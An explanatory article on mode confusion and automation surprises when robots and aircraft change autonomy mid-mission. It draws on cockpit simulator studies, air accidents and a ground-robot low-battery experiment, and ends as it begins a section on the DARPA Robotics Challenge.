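# Mode confusion and automation surprises when a robot's autonomy changes during a mission

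## What modes, authority and automation surprises are

Many robots and uncrewed aircraft can change how much they do on their own partway through a mission. A quadcopter may be under a person's manual control at one moment and follow a stored route the next. A ground robot may drive itself to a doorway and then wait for its operator to steer it through. These changes let one person run several vehicles, and let a vehicle carry on when that person is busy or out of radio contact. They can also leave the person wrong about who is steering and what the vehicle will do next. Aviation psychologists have studied the same problem in airliner cockpits since the early 1990s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

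### A quadcopter turns for home

In an imaginary mission, one operator at a ground control station (the computers, displays and controls people use to operate uncrewed vehicles) supervises two quadcopters, a fixed-wing aircraft and a ground robot. The first quadcopter's software keeps it hovering beside a damaged bridge pier while the operator turns and tilts the camera to look for cracks.

The battery then falls to a limit that the crew set before take-off. The flight software ends the hover and starts a failsafe, a preprogrammed behaviour that begins when the vehicle detects a fault or a limit. This failsafe makes the quadcopter climb to a safe height, fly to its launch point and land. The mode annunciator, a label at the edge of the screen that names the active mode, changes from HOLD to RETURN. The operator is looking at the pier, which slides out of the picture. The operator assumes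 that a gust has moved the aircraft and pushes the stick forward. That push would move the quadcopter forward during a hover, but during the return it makes the quadcopter fly home faster.

| Moment | Who controls the path | Who controls the camera | Who may take the path back | What the operator believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering at the pier | Software | Operator | Operator, with the stick | It is hovering (true) |
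| Battery reaches the first limit | Software | Operator | Operator, but only with a cancel button | It is hovering (false) |
| Operator pushes the stick | Software | Operator | Operator, but only with a cancel button | It is hovering and responding to the stick (false) |
| Battery reaches a second, lower limit | Software | Operator | Nobody | It is flying home (true) and the cancel button still works (false) |

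In the last row, the operator knows the mode's name from reading the label but is still wrong about something important.

### Modes, transitions and autonomy levels

A mode is a state in which a machine follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have a different effect in another mode. The quadcopter's stick is one example. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives a household example. A viewer starts a film with a universal remote control, the telephone rings, and the mute button does nothing because the remote is still in video-recorder mode and muting works only in television mode.

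The number of modes, counted by their rules, can differ from the number of labels on the screen. The quadcopter shows two labels, HOLD and RETURN, but has three modes, because the cancel button works only until the second battery limit. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, base their formal definition on a similar test, in which an observer can tell two modes apart only if the system may later behave differently in a way that matters for safety.

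A transition is a change from one mode to another, whoever or whatever starts it. It is indirect if the operator did not directly command it. The battery limit caused an indirect transition at the bridge, even though someone, perhaps a colleague, had chosen that limit earlier.

The autonomy level, a different quantity, is how much of a task the machine decides and does itself, from manual remote control to carrying out a goal alone. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* gives a similar definition as the predominant one in its field: the degree to which a robot operates without continuous human supervision or intervention. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) has two levels. At one, a person drives it with a joypad; at the other, the person clicks a point on the map and the robot finds its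 own way there.

Knowing the level of autonomy does not tell an operator what the stick will do. The software flies in both HOLD and RETURN, but the stick has a different effect in each. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, raise further objections to fixed scales of autonomy, which they trace to a ten-level scale from 1978. They argue that the roles of person and machine cannot change within a level, that a handful of levels cannot cover the variety of a real mission, and that the scales give no rules for moving between levels.

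Tessier and Dehais also distinguish automation from autonomy. They class a cruise missile as only automatic, because people made all the choices before launch. The quadcopter's return is automatic in the same sense, because its limit, height and destination were all set before take-off. This doesn't make the return any easier to follow for an operator who is looking at a bridge pier.

### Authority over one function at a time

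Authority is the right to control a given function of a vehicle, such as steering, altitude or camera, when another agent also claims it. Tessier and Dehais define it for one resource and two agents. One agent has authority over the resource, with respect to the other, if it can control the resource to the other's detriment. Any authority that one agent gains, the other loses. The weakest grade of authority is permission to use a function when it is free, and the strongest is control that nobody can take away.

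Under this definition, the question "who has the quadcopter?" has no single answer. During the return, the software controls the path and the operator controls the camera, and neither arrangement is a fault. A second analyst with a claim on the camera would add another pair of claimants, but their relation would not affect who steers. The camera still turns when the operator turns it, as it did during the hover, and an operator who takes this as a sign of command over the whole aircraft will be wrong about the path.

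An operator can also have authority without using it. Between the two battery limits, the operator can cancel the robot's return at any time but does not, because they do not know the robot is returning.

Initiative is the right to start a change of goal, action or autonomy level, and a designer can grant it separately from authority. At the first battery limit, for example, the software had the initiative to begin the return, while the operator kept the authority to end it.

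### Three arrangements for changing autonomy

Tessier and Dehais find three views in the literature on who may change the level of autonomy during the mission: only the human, only the machine, or both.

If only the human may change the mode, the quadcopter at the bridge shows a low-battery warning and keeps hovering until the operator orders it home. Tessier and Dehais call this arrangement adjustable autonomy. The operator can consider things the software has no data on, such as how useful thirty more seconds at the pier would be. But the operator may react too slowly or wrongly, and a distracted operator may lose the aircraft.

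If only the machine may change its autonomy, the arrangement is usually called adaptive autonomy. The return then starts at the limit, and the operator has no button to stop it. Reactions can be faster, and designers can define the behaviour closely for situations they foresaw. But a person who sees the machine making a mistake cannot take over.

In the third arrangement, mixed initiative, both the operator and the software may change who controls what. The software can start the return, and the operator can cancel it. Tessier and Dehais think this is the best approach in principle, provided that designers tune it properly. They also point out that some designs don't specify who has priority when the operator and the software disagree.

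One vehicle can combine these arrangements. In the bridge case, the camera is under the human-only rule throughout. The path is under mixed initiative until the second battery limit and under the machine-only rule after that.

Jiang and Arkin (2015) give the standard definition of mixed initiative for robots in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*. They define it as a way for people and robots to collaborate in which each takes initiative from the other, or gives it up, as opportunities arise during the mission. They use "initiative" to mean a piece of the mission, from low-level motion control to the choice of goals. An initiative is mixed "only when each member is authorized to intervene and seize control of ..."

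The last condition, that each side be able to take over, matters most. The phrase "mixed initiative" came from research on computer tutors and conversational programs, where definitions did not require this. Jiang and Arkin found that roboticists had then applied the phrase to systems in which the person could take control from the robot but not the reverse.

Jiang and Arkin also measure how much of a mission is mixed. They divide it into goal setting, planning and execution, list the phases that the human may control and those that the robot may control, and count the phases on both lists:

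|I_human ∩ I_robot| = 0, 1, 2 or 3

The quadcopter's failsafe scores surprisingly high on this count. It replaces the goal of inspecting the pier with that of returning to the launch point, supplies its own plan and carries it out. Until the second limit, the operator can take back the goal, the plan and its execution. The trigger is just a battery reading, but Jiang and Arkin include systems that only react to a stimulus, so even a very simple mechanism can have initiative over the goal of the whole flight.

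Researchers use "adjustable autonomy" in two senses. Tessier and Dehais use it narrowly, for systems in which only the human changes the level of autonomy, which Chiou and colleagues call human-initiative control. Others use it for any system whose autonomy can change during operation, including systems that make the change themselves. A buyer or assessor therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether the vehicle can change level without being asked.

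### Supervisory control and mental models

The operator at the bridge works under supervisory control, in which the person sets goals, watches and steps in, while software does the continuous steering. With four vehicles, the operator could hardly work any other way. For most of the mission, the operator therefore infers what a vehicle is doing from displays and from an idea of how it behaves.

That idea is a mental model, the operator's internal picture of how the machine behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. Bredereke and Lankenau stress that these models are unstable. People learn and forget, and during a task they reduce what they know to the parts that seem relevant. An operator could explain the battery failsafe perfectly at the morning briefing, then leave it out of their mental model that afternoon while counting cracks.

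Andre and Degani list three things a person needs to anticipate a machine's behavior: an accurate model of its states and transitions, a way to sense the events that trigger the transitions, and a way to track the current state. A correct model is therefore not enough by itself. Together the three come close to mode awareness, which means knowing the active mode, what it will do and what will change it. The operator in the last row of the table knew the name of the mode, but not what it would do or what would change it.

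### Mode confusion, mode error and automation surprise

Writers often use these terms interchangeably, but they mean different things. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode is active or what that mode does. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode. An automation surprise is machine behaviour that the operator did not expect, whether or not mode confusion is the cause.

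At the bridge, mode confusion began when the battery reached its first limit and the operator's belief about the hover became false. The operator had done nothing wrong and noticed nothing odd. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) classes mode confusion as a type of automation surprise, as do Bredereke and Lankenau, but the false belief can come well before the surprise. In a small worked example by Bredereke and Lankenau, the machine and the user's mental model diverge at the second input, but the user sees no unexpected output until the fourth.

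Andre and Degani recount a mode error with a long delay of this kind, which Degani made while driving on a rainy night. He had set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the rain stopped, he pressed the accelerator, overriding the cruise control, and drove at 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that it was engaged. At his exit he lifted his foot to slow down on the ramp. That would have been the right action with the cruise control off, but because it was engaged, the car slowed to just under 40 and then accelerated into the curve before an intersection, which luckily was empty. The dashboard would not have helped him, because the controls looked the same whether the system was merely switched on or was waiting to resume.

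An automation surprise can happen without a mode error. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, attribute these surprises to mistaken beliefs about what the automation is set up to do, is doing or will do. A mode error or an indirect transition can cause this mismatch. People can also be surprised when the automation fails to act, as when an airliner flies past the point where its crew expected it to start descending.

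Bredereke and Lankenau's wheelchair robot illustrates the indirect transition. The driver steers with a joystick, and the software switches to an obstacle-avoidance mode automatically when something is in the way. A driver who has not noticed the change will probably hold the joystick still, and will be surprised when the chair continues along the wrong track after passing the obstacle. Bredereke and Lankenau added a feature to correct this. An automation surprise can also happen without mode confusion. The operator of the four vehicles may know that the second quadcopter is returning home and that it steers around obstacles, but will still be surprised by a sharp turn if they have not seen the crane.

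Conversely, a mode error can produce no surprise, or produce one too late. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, about 1,000 feet per minute, but the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, in which the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute. It was night and the weather was poor, so the crew could not see the ground, which could have alerted them to the error.

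An error can also stay hidden because its effect looks right. If the quadcopter's route home passes the pier, the operator's push on the stick brings the pier back into view sooner, giving the operator one more reason to believe the aircraft is hovering.

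## How pilots lose track of cockpit automation

An airliner's autopilot can change mode dozens of times on a short flight. The two pilots miss some of these changes, even though they have trained on the aircraft type and labels in front of them show each change. Simulator studies since the early 1990s have recorded which changes pilots miss and, to some extent, why.

### How an autopilot changes mode

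*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes in detail the two places where pilots of a Boeing 737-300 can instruct the autopilot. One is the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons where a pilot sets a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, and engages a mode to reach it. The other is the flight management system, a computer with a keyboard and small screen where the pilots type in the whole route. Two modes, lateral navigation and vertical navigation, then follow that route from one stored target to the next without further input.

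Suppose the pilot sets 5,000 feet on the panel and engages vertical speed mode with a steep rate of climb, which the autopilot then holds. If the climb is too steep, the aircraft slows down. When its airspeed leaves the permitted range, the software switches to level change mode, which protects the airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. When the aircraft levels off at 5,000 feet, the software switches again, to altitude hold. The pilot selected only the first of these three modes. If a controller then clears the flight to 10,000 feet, the pilot must both set the new altitude and engage a climb mode, or the aircraft stays at 5,000 feet.

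Some modes are only armed when the pilot selects them. They engage later, when a condition is met, and another mode controls the aircraft until then. The approach mode, for instance, engages once the aircraft picks up two radio beams that lead to the runway, the localizer for direction and the glideslope for descent.

An airliner's flight mode annunciator is a set of short labels on the display that also shows the aircraft's attitude. It shows thrust, roll and pitch modes in separate places and distinguishes armed modes from active ones. But it shows a transition only after the transition has happened. In *The integrated mode management interface*, Hutchins counts anticipating automatic transitions as part of managing modes, along with choosing and engaging them. To anticipate these transitions, the pilot needs to know the automation's logic.

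### Transitions that nobody commanded

Sarter and Woods studied 737-300 pilots in three ways. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking when the flight management system had surprised them, and 135 replied. They watched ten crews learn the aircraft over fifteen simulator sessions. Then they designed a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the problems they had collected, and had twenty pilots fly it. Fourteen of the twenty averaged about 1,000 hours in this kind of cockpit, and six were finishing their training. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to answer the questionnaire, so its counts are better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur than of how common they are.

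In the questionnaire, pilots gave 28 reports of mode transitions they had not commanded. Most concerned the switch from vertical speed to level change described above, which can alter the rate of climb dramatically without any pilot input. In the simulator, Sarter and Woods asked pilots what would happen if the aircraft climbed too steeply in vertical speed mode. The six new pilots didn't know, and neither did five of the fourteen experienced ones.

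A pilot's own input can also cause an indirect transition if its effect depends on a mode the pilot has not noticed. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. According to Sarter and Woods, who rely on a trade magazine's report of the investigation, the software had entered a levelling-off mode because the aircraft had come within 200 feet of its target altitude. The pilot then selected a lower altitude, which in that mode engaged another mode called open descent. In open descent, the engines go to idle, the autopilot holds the speed by lowering the nose, and the altitude limits stored in the computer no longer apply. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle. The pilot's unawareness of the levelling-off mode is inferred from his actions.

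### Several modes and several targets

At any moment an airliner has one mode for thrust, another for roll and another for pitch, and the target for each may be set on the panel or stored in the computer. The aircraft won't descend below the panel altitude, even if the computer has a lower one programmed, so a pilot who forgets to lower the panel altitude will fly past the programmed descent point at cruising height. Eight of the twenty pilots in the simulator similarly engaged the approach mode without first lowering the panel altitude, and were surprised that the aircraft didn't start down.

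One crew in the survey had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude in the computer. At the descent point the aircraft stayed level, and while the pilots worked out why, the airspeed fell from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a 6,000-foot-per-minute drop to regain its stored path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and raised the airspeed to the aircraft's limit.

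Modes that do nearly the same job can also differ in whether they apply altitude limits. In a 2007 safety report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the captain of a Boeing 757 described an approach on which the first officer selected 6,100 feet and engaged flight level change. That mode flies to the selected altitude regardless of any limits on the way. While the captain was busy checking the computer's programming, the aircraft got down to about 9,400 feet shortly before a point it had to cross at 10,000 feet or higher.

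Sarter and Woods found that moving between intermediate levels of automation causes more trouble than taking over by hand, because pilots lose track of which targets are in force when they leave the stored route for a panel mode and later return to it. Pilots make these changes mostly during climb and descent, when the crew is already busy.

### Weak feedback

During the final descent of the simulated flight, the researchers cut the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indication and guidance bars disappeared from the attitude display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice (the researchers did not time this exactly), although they were looking straight at that display. The missing indications were the only sign of the failure there, and people are slow to notice when something is missing. A warning flag appeared only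 on the standby attitude indicator, a backup instrument.

The information pilots need is often present but scattered. To predict what the aircraft will do at the next descent point, a pilot may have to combine labels on one display with a number on the panel and another number several pages deep in the computer. Some older cues, such as moving throttles and changes in engine sound, are weaker or absent in newer designs. According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover their mistake from the aircraft's behaviour rather than its displays, and by then there may be little room to recover.

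### Gaps in knowledge

The twenty pilots had little difficulty with routine work such as changing a route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse on questions about how the modes behave in unusual situations.

| Question | Correct answers, out of 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How to abort a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 |
| Which two main mode labels appear during the take-off roll | 5 |
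| At what height the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the approach mode once it is following both beams | 3 |
| How the system holds speed in one common type of programmed descent | 9 |

The first question matters because, below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines towards take-off thrust. A pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect it, or they will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left that step out. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and could not say what it was for. Three others could describe the relevant modes correctly afterwards but had not used what they knew, which psychologists call inert knowledge. The pilots only described the procedure, so the result doesn't show how they would have handled a real abort, but a pilot at 40 knots has little time to reason it out.

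Experience gave pilots a limited advantage. The fourteen experienced pilots did clearly better than the six new ones on only three tasks, although they were far less likely to forget to engage a mode after setting a target. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots have few chances to discover such gaps on routine airline flights, because they keep to a handful of methods that work and unusual situations seldom arise.

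### Where pilots look

Pilots can't watch the mode labels for a whole flight. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist, has used four factors to model where pilots look: how much an indication stands out, how fast it changes, how much effort it takes to look there, and how much it matters to the task. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, argue that only the last factor comes from the pilot, who has to know enough about the situation to judge what matters. Mode labels change rarely compared with speed or altitude, so a pilot who doesn't expect a transition has little reason to look at them.

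Randall Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens measured this on the Boeing 747-400. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation Mumaw gave while working for Boeing, describes the plan of the experiment. Twenty 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, half of them captains, flew a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded their eye movements. An experimenter acted as the second pilot. The scenario included a runway change, altered altitude limits, instructions to leave the stored route, and deliberately wrong mode labels.

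On the 747-400 a green box surrounds a new mode label for the first ten seconds. The researchers allowed twenty seconds and then counted the changes that the pilot had not looked at:

- 34 per cent of the modes that the pilot had selected by hand
- 31 per cent of automatic changes that the pilot could expect
- 40 per cent of automatic changes that were less expected

I would have expected a wider spread.

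Pilots checked the mode no more reliably after pressing a button themselves than after an automatic change, even though pressing a button does not guarantee that the mode engages.

Three times in each flight, the experimenters replaced a label with one that was wrong for that phase and left it up for several minutes. Pilots looked at the wrong labels on 31 occasions but called out the error only once. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots either looked at the label without taking it in, or took it in but did not know the modes well enough to see that it was wrong.

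Another event in the same flight supports the second reading, at least for some pilots. During the cruise, the aircraft was in a form of vertical navigation labelled VNAV ALT, which holds altitude and does not begin the descent at the programmed point. Four of the twenty pilots switched to the correct form, VNAV PTH, in time. Nine looked at the label and did nothing. The other seven either never looked at it or flew while the eye tracker was losing data. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of those who missed the descent said they were surprised.

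The VNAV ALT finding is stronger evidence than the percentages because the researchers could also see what the pilots did about the change. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot can stare at a display while daydreaming or listening to the radio, and can pick up some changes from the corner of the eye, so where a pilot looks does not show for certain whether the pilot noticed a change.

An experiment by Björklund and colleagues, which Mumaw and colleagues summarise, shows more directly that pilots rely on expectation. Six crews each flew a simulated 737 from Amsterdam to London twice. Over the twelve flights the modes changed 521 times, or about 43 per flight. Airline policy required a pilot to notice each change, check the label and call it out. The crews made 146 callouts, and in 114 of them the pilot spoke before looking at the label. Those pilots were announcing the mode they expected.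 Where eye-tracking data existed, the crews failed to look at 40 per cent of the changes within twenty seconds, about as often as on the 747-400.

### Korean Air Lines 007

In 1983 a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul drifted steadily north of its route into Soviet airspace. A Soviet fighter shot it down more than five hours into the flight, killing all 269 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, published a second investigation in 1993, after Russia handed over the flight recorders.

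The flight recorders established that the autopilot held a constant magnetic heading of 245 degrees from soon after take-off until the attack. It should have been following the route stored in the inertial navigation system, which calculates the aircraft's position from its motion.

Two sequences of events would produce that track, and the investigators did not choose between them. The crew may have left the autopilot in heading mode, or they may have selected navigation mode when the aircraft was already more than 7.5 nautical miles from the route, too far for the system to capture it. In the second case, navigation mode would have been armed but not engaged, and the autopilot would have kept holding the heading because the aircraft never came close enough to the route.

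The crew's beliefs are harder to establish. They reported passing their waypoints as though they were on the route, which suggests they thought the navigation mode was steering. The cockpit voice recording covers only the last half hour and contains no sign that they knew they were off course. It also doesn't show whether they forgot to select the mode, or selected it and thought it was active when it was only armed. The difference matters to a designer because a reminder to select the mode would help only in the first case, and a clearer distinction between armed and active modes would help only in the second.

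### Opaque design or missing knowledge

Woods and Sarter focus mainly on design. They find that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They would start by reducing the number and complexity of modes, though they acknowledge that customer demands and the pursuit of efficiency encourage more modes and greater complexity.

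Designers whom Woods and Sarter interviewed often saw these events differently. Some replied that the system had "performed as designed", or that its logic was clear and some pilots just had trouble with modern technology. Others pointed to real constraints, such as cost, regulation and compatibility with an earlier aircraft. Woods and Sarter describe the events as breakdowns in coordination between pilot and machine, and object to treating either one as the part that failed.

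Mumaw argued that pilots needed better knowledge and training. Pilots moving to a new aircraft learned how to operate the basic modes, but not why the modes existed or when to use each, and airlines expected them to pick up the rest on the job. There they had no teacher, and the aircraft's logic was so complicated that its behaviour could look inconsistent. Mumaw also argued that better training could reach most pilots sooner than better displays, because airliners stay in service for decades. Boeing's programme also included new displays, on a longer timetable.

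Accident records do not settle whether cockpit automation is well designed, because pilots' skill hides much of the problem. Woods and Sarter saw many coordination failures in simulators and fewer in daily operations, where most had no serious consequences. A small number contributed to accidents. Pilots avoid modes they distrust, and airlines write procedures to work around awkward ones. Manufacturers and researchers can therefore disagree about whether the result reflects a sound design or people compensating for a poor one.

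The simulator results count against any remedy that addresses only the display or only the pilot. A brighter label might have helped the pilots who never looked at VNAV ALT, but it would have done little for the nine who looked and did not act. They needed either to know what the label implied or to see a display that showed the aircraft would not descend. Practice alone does not seem to close the gaps either, since 1,000 hours had helped little on most of the tasks. Pilots have little to learn from if the displays do not show what the automation is doing. All of these studies used small groups of pilots on aircraft types that entered service before 2000, so their percentages should not be read as error rates for current airliners.

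### What depends on the cockpit

Some of these findings are specific to airliners. Dividing the automation into thrust, roll and pitch modes suits an aircraft on a long planned route, and ground robots have no equivalent to the details of vertical navigation. Pilots also have safeguards that many robot operators lack: a colleague who can cross-check, compulsory callouts, lengthy training on a single aircraft type, and the ability to feel the aircraft speed up or tilt. Weak feedback is also partly specific to the cockpit, since it depends on which of those cues a design preserves.

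The other mechanisms can occur wherever a machine changes mode and a person has something else to do. Software can make an indirect transition in any vehicle with a failsafe, and an operator can mistake an armed mode for an active one wherever a function waits for a condition. Targets can conflict whenever an operator can set them in two places. People who do not expect a change tend not to look for it, whether the label is in front of them or on one of four screens. An operator at the bridge who reads RETURN and still expects the stick to work as it did in the hover is much like the nine pilots who read VNAV ALT without acting.

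## How operators lose track of remote robots

An airline pilot who misses a mode label may still feel the aircraft tilt, but the operator of a remote robot can't feel it move and learns of a transition only from what the radio link carries and the screen shows. A French experiment from 2012 shows that even trained operators can miss a transition under these conditions.

### What the operator no longer feels or sees

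Suppose the operator of the four vehicles is steering the ground robot towards a doorway using its camera, and the robot's software takes over and starts to turn back. Someone riding on the robot would feel the turn begin, but the operator sees the doorway slide to one side of the picture. The same thing would happen if a wheel slipped on gravel or the camera panned, so the operator has to guess the cause. Explanations that don't involve a mode change come to mind easily, as the gust did at the bridge.

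The camera view is also narrow. To read a sign or look for cracks, the operator moves the camera in close, and the view then shows little of where the vehicle is heading.

Delay makes it harder for operators to tell whether a robot is responding to their inputs. If the video arrives half a second late, the robot seems to keep rolling for half a second after the operator lets go of the stick, and the operator learns to ignore this. A robot that keeps rolling because its software has taken over looks the same at first. During a longer outage, the operator can't see the software take over at all. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe an outage in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, about a 2015 contest for disaster-response robots run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their team lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in a zone that should have had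 full communications.

Operators also have other tasks. Tessier and Dehais use "neglect" for both communication delays and periods when the operator is absent or busy, but the two may affect mode awareness differently. An operator knows there is something to catch up on after an outage, but may not realize this after being busy with a close-up task.

### A low battery during target identification

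In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) staged a situation much like the bridge incident with a real ground robot. The thirteen participants worked at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, and had operated robots before. Each sat in a closed room, out of sight of the outdoor area where the robot drove, and worked from a single 24-inch screen. The upper part of the screen showed panoramic video from the robot, and the rest showed a map, a message panel, status icons, a mode annunciator and a strip naming the current mission stage.

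The robot had two modes. In manual mode the operator drove it with a joystick. In supervised mode it followed waypoints by itself, but moving the joystick overrode the software until the operator let go.

The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove to a search area and scanned for a target, a striped metal object with a short message on each side. Once it was near the target, a message on the screen asked the operator to take manual control and compare the two messages, which were readable only from within 1.5 metres. While the operator was doing this, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event. The software switched to supervised mode and sent the robot back to base by the shortest route. Three things changed on the screen:

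- The battery icon turned orange, with the words "Low battery" below it.
- The mode annunciator changed to "Supervised" and flashed twice.
- The mission stage changed from "Search Target" to "Back to Base".

The participants had already practised driving the robot in both modes for 20 minutes. The researchers had told them that the battery might run low, taught them the signs, and had them detect and handle a low battery once. The correct response was to let the robot go home immediately. Participants had also practised for a lost radio link, a lost GPS signal and a failed ultrasound sensor, so that they would not be waiting for the battery in particular. The researchers then checked that everyone had understood the procedures.

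### What the thirteen operators did

Nine of the thirteen participants kept trying to identify the target. Whenever they released the joystick, the robot rolled away, so they took over again and drove it back. They had 50 seconds to find out why. Afterwards, all nine said the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had not noticed the low battery or any other changes on the screen. The other four reported noticing the failure quickly, and let the robot go.

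The robot's misbehaviour surprised the nine operators, but they watched it for most of a minute without working out that the robot's mode had changed. Airline crews, by contrast, usually discover a mode problem from the aircraft's behaviour. The joystick may have misled the operators, because the robot obeyed it whenever they held it, just as it would have in manual mode.

An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked, and electrodes on the chest recorded their heart rates, which the researchers compared with a three-minute rest before the mission. The two groups differed on every measure after the battery event:

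| Measure during the robot's return | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the battery icon | None | All |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Average number of areas looked at, out of nine | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Switching of gaze between areas, compared with the stage before | Slower | Faster |
| Average heart rate above resting level, in beats per minute | 16.8 | 3.2 |

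Among the nine, the narrowing had started earlier. They spent a larger share of their time on the video with each stage of the mission, and were already looking at fewer areas when they took manual control to identify the target. Their heart rates also rose at that point, and again during the return.

The Boeing 747 pilots who looked at the VNAV ALT label without acting may not have known what it implied. These robot operators had learned shortly before the mission what the orange icon meant, but nine of them never looked at it. More teaching about its meaning would probably not have helped them.

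### Perseveration and attentional tunnelling

Dehais and colleagues describe the nine as perseverating, or continuing an activity after it is no longer relevant. They link perseveration to attentional tunnelling, which is focusing so strongly on one display or task that you miss information elsewhere, even alarms. Tunnelling also happens to people aboard the vehicle. Tessier and Dehais cite a report in which France's air accident investigators attribute more than 40 per cent of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to tunnelling.

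"Perseveration" does not describe the nine very well, because they did not know that the task had become pointless. An operator who believes the robot is in manual mode, and who has not yet read both messages, is right to keep driving. On this reading, the nine persisted because they had missed the signals, so their persistence is weak evidence of whether they could have given up the target had they known.

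Dehais and colleagues also suggest a psychological explanation: the longer and more strongly people have committed to a goal, the harder they find it to drop, even when it no longer matters. One way to separate the two explanations is to make sure operators know about the battery and see whether they still persist. In a follow-up test, the same laboratory replaced the video with a written warning, and most operators gave up the target. This suggests that missing information was the larger part of the problem.

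The study also proposes assessing a person and a machine working together by looking for conflict, which Dehais and colleagues define as the impossibility of reaching a goal that matters. Assessors usually count human errors, meaning departures from procedure, but procedures are not always well defined, and experienced operators sometimes improve on them. Here the robot kept leaving for home and the operator kept driving it back to read the target, so neither goal could be reached. Software could detect this pattern by comparing repeated joystick inputs with the planned route, without any data on what the operator believed. Those inputs alone would not show whether the operator was confused or was overriding the return on purpose.

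### How far the experiment supports its conclusions

The experiment's firmest result is that trained operators can miss several visual signs of a mode change on the screen they are using. The evidence is strongest for the battery icon, because the nine participants said they had not seen it and the eye tracker recorded no glances at it. For the mode annunciator and the mission stage, Dehais and colleagues report only what the participants said. Tessier and Dehais, in a shorter account of the same experiment, write that the eye-tracking data showed those areas had gone unseen too. Some participants may still have noticed the flashing label in their peripheral vision, but none of the nine acted on it.

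The experiment cannot show how common such misses are. With nine out of thirteen, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true proportion runs from about 39 to 91 per cent. Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample limits their conclusions and that chance may have played a part. All the participants came from one institute, and each met one kind of failure in one short mission. Operators might do better after months of practice on the robot, or worse if they had three other vehicles to watch.

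The causes are even less certain. Dehais and colleagues argue that stress from the conflict with the robot narrowed the operators' attention. But the signals appeared when the mode changed, before the operators began struggling with the robot for control. The struggle therefore cannot explain why they missed the signals at first, though it might explain why they did not find them during the next 50 seconds.

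The experiment also had no condition without a conflict. The battery event always came last, after close manual driving had already raised the operators' heart rates and drawn their eyes to the video. Both trends might have continued during another 50 seconds of the same driving with a full battery. Dehais and colleagues reply that stress is the more likely explanation because the visual demands of the task did not increase after the battery event. But they did not measure those demands separately, and a robot that keeps rolling away is presumably harder to hold near a target than one that stays put.

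The researchers ran statistical tests only on the nine, because four people were too few to analyse. The comparison in the table is therefore descriptive. It is also weakened by the way the researchers grouped participants, which was based on what they did after the event. An operator who lets the robot drive home has no more driving to do, so one would expect a slower heart rate and a wandering gaze regardless of why the others missed the signals.

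Differences from before the battery event are more informative because the conflict cannot have caused them. At every earlier stage, the four who noticed the event had looked at more areas of the screen and spent less time on the video. Their heart rates were also lower during the search and the identification. This suggests that noticing the event depended partly on a habit of looking around the screen. Dehais and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study by Thomas and Wickens in which participants who scanned more displays, and scanned them more often, were also better at detecting unusual events. Because only four people noticed the battery event, this explanation needs further research.

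The signals may have been too weak. All three were visual and competed with the video the operator needed for driving. The mission also contained just one failure, and people often miss the first failure of an automated system when they have competing goals. The experiment did not test a sound or a larger warning, so it cannot show whether the problem was narrow attention or weak signals. A sound might not have been enough, since Dehais and colleagues cite earlier research in which pilots persisted despite auditory alarms.

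A stronger test would give some operators no battery event and the others one at a random moment, including when they are only watching the robot drive. Researchers could then compare the same task with and without the conflict, and see whether operators also miss the signals when their hands are free.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge finals

Twenty-three teams competed in the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015. Their semi-autonomous robots had to carry out disaster-response tasks over degraded communications. According to *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), each team developed its own method of controlling its robot.

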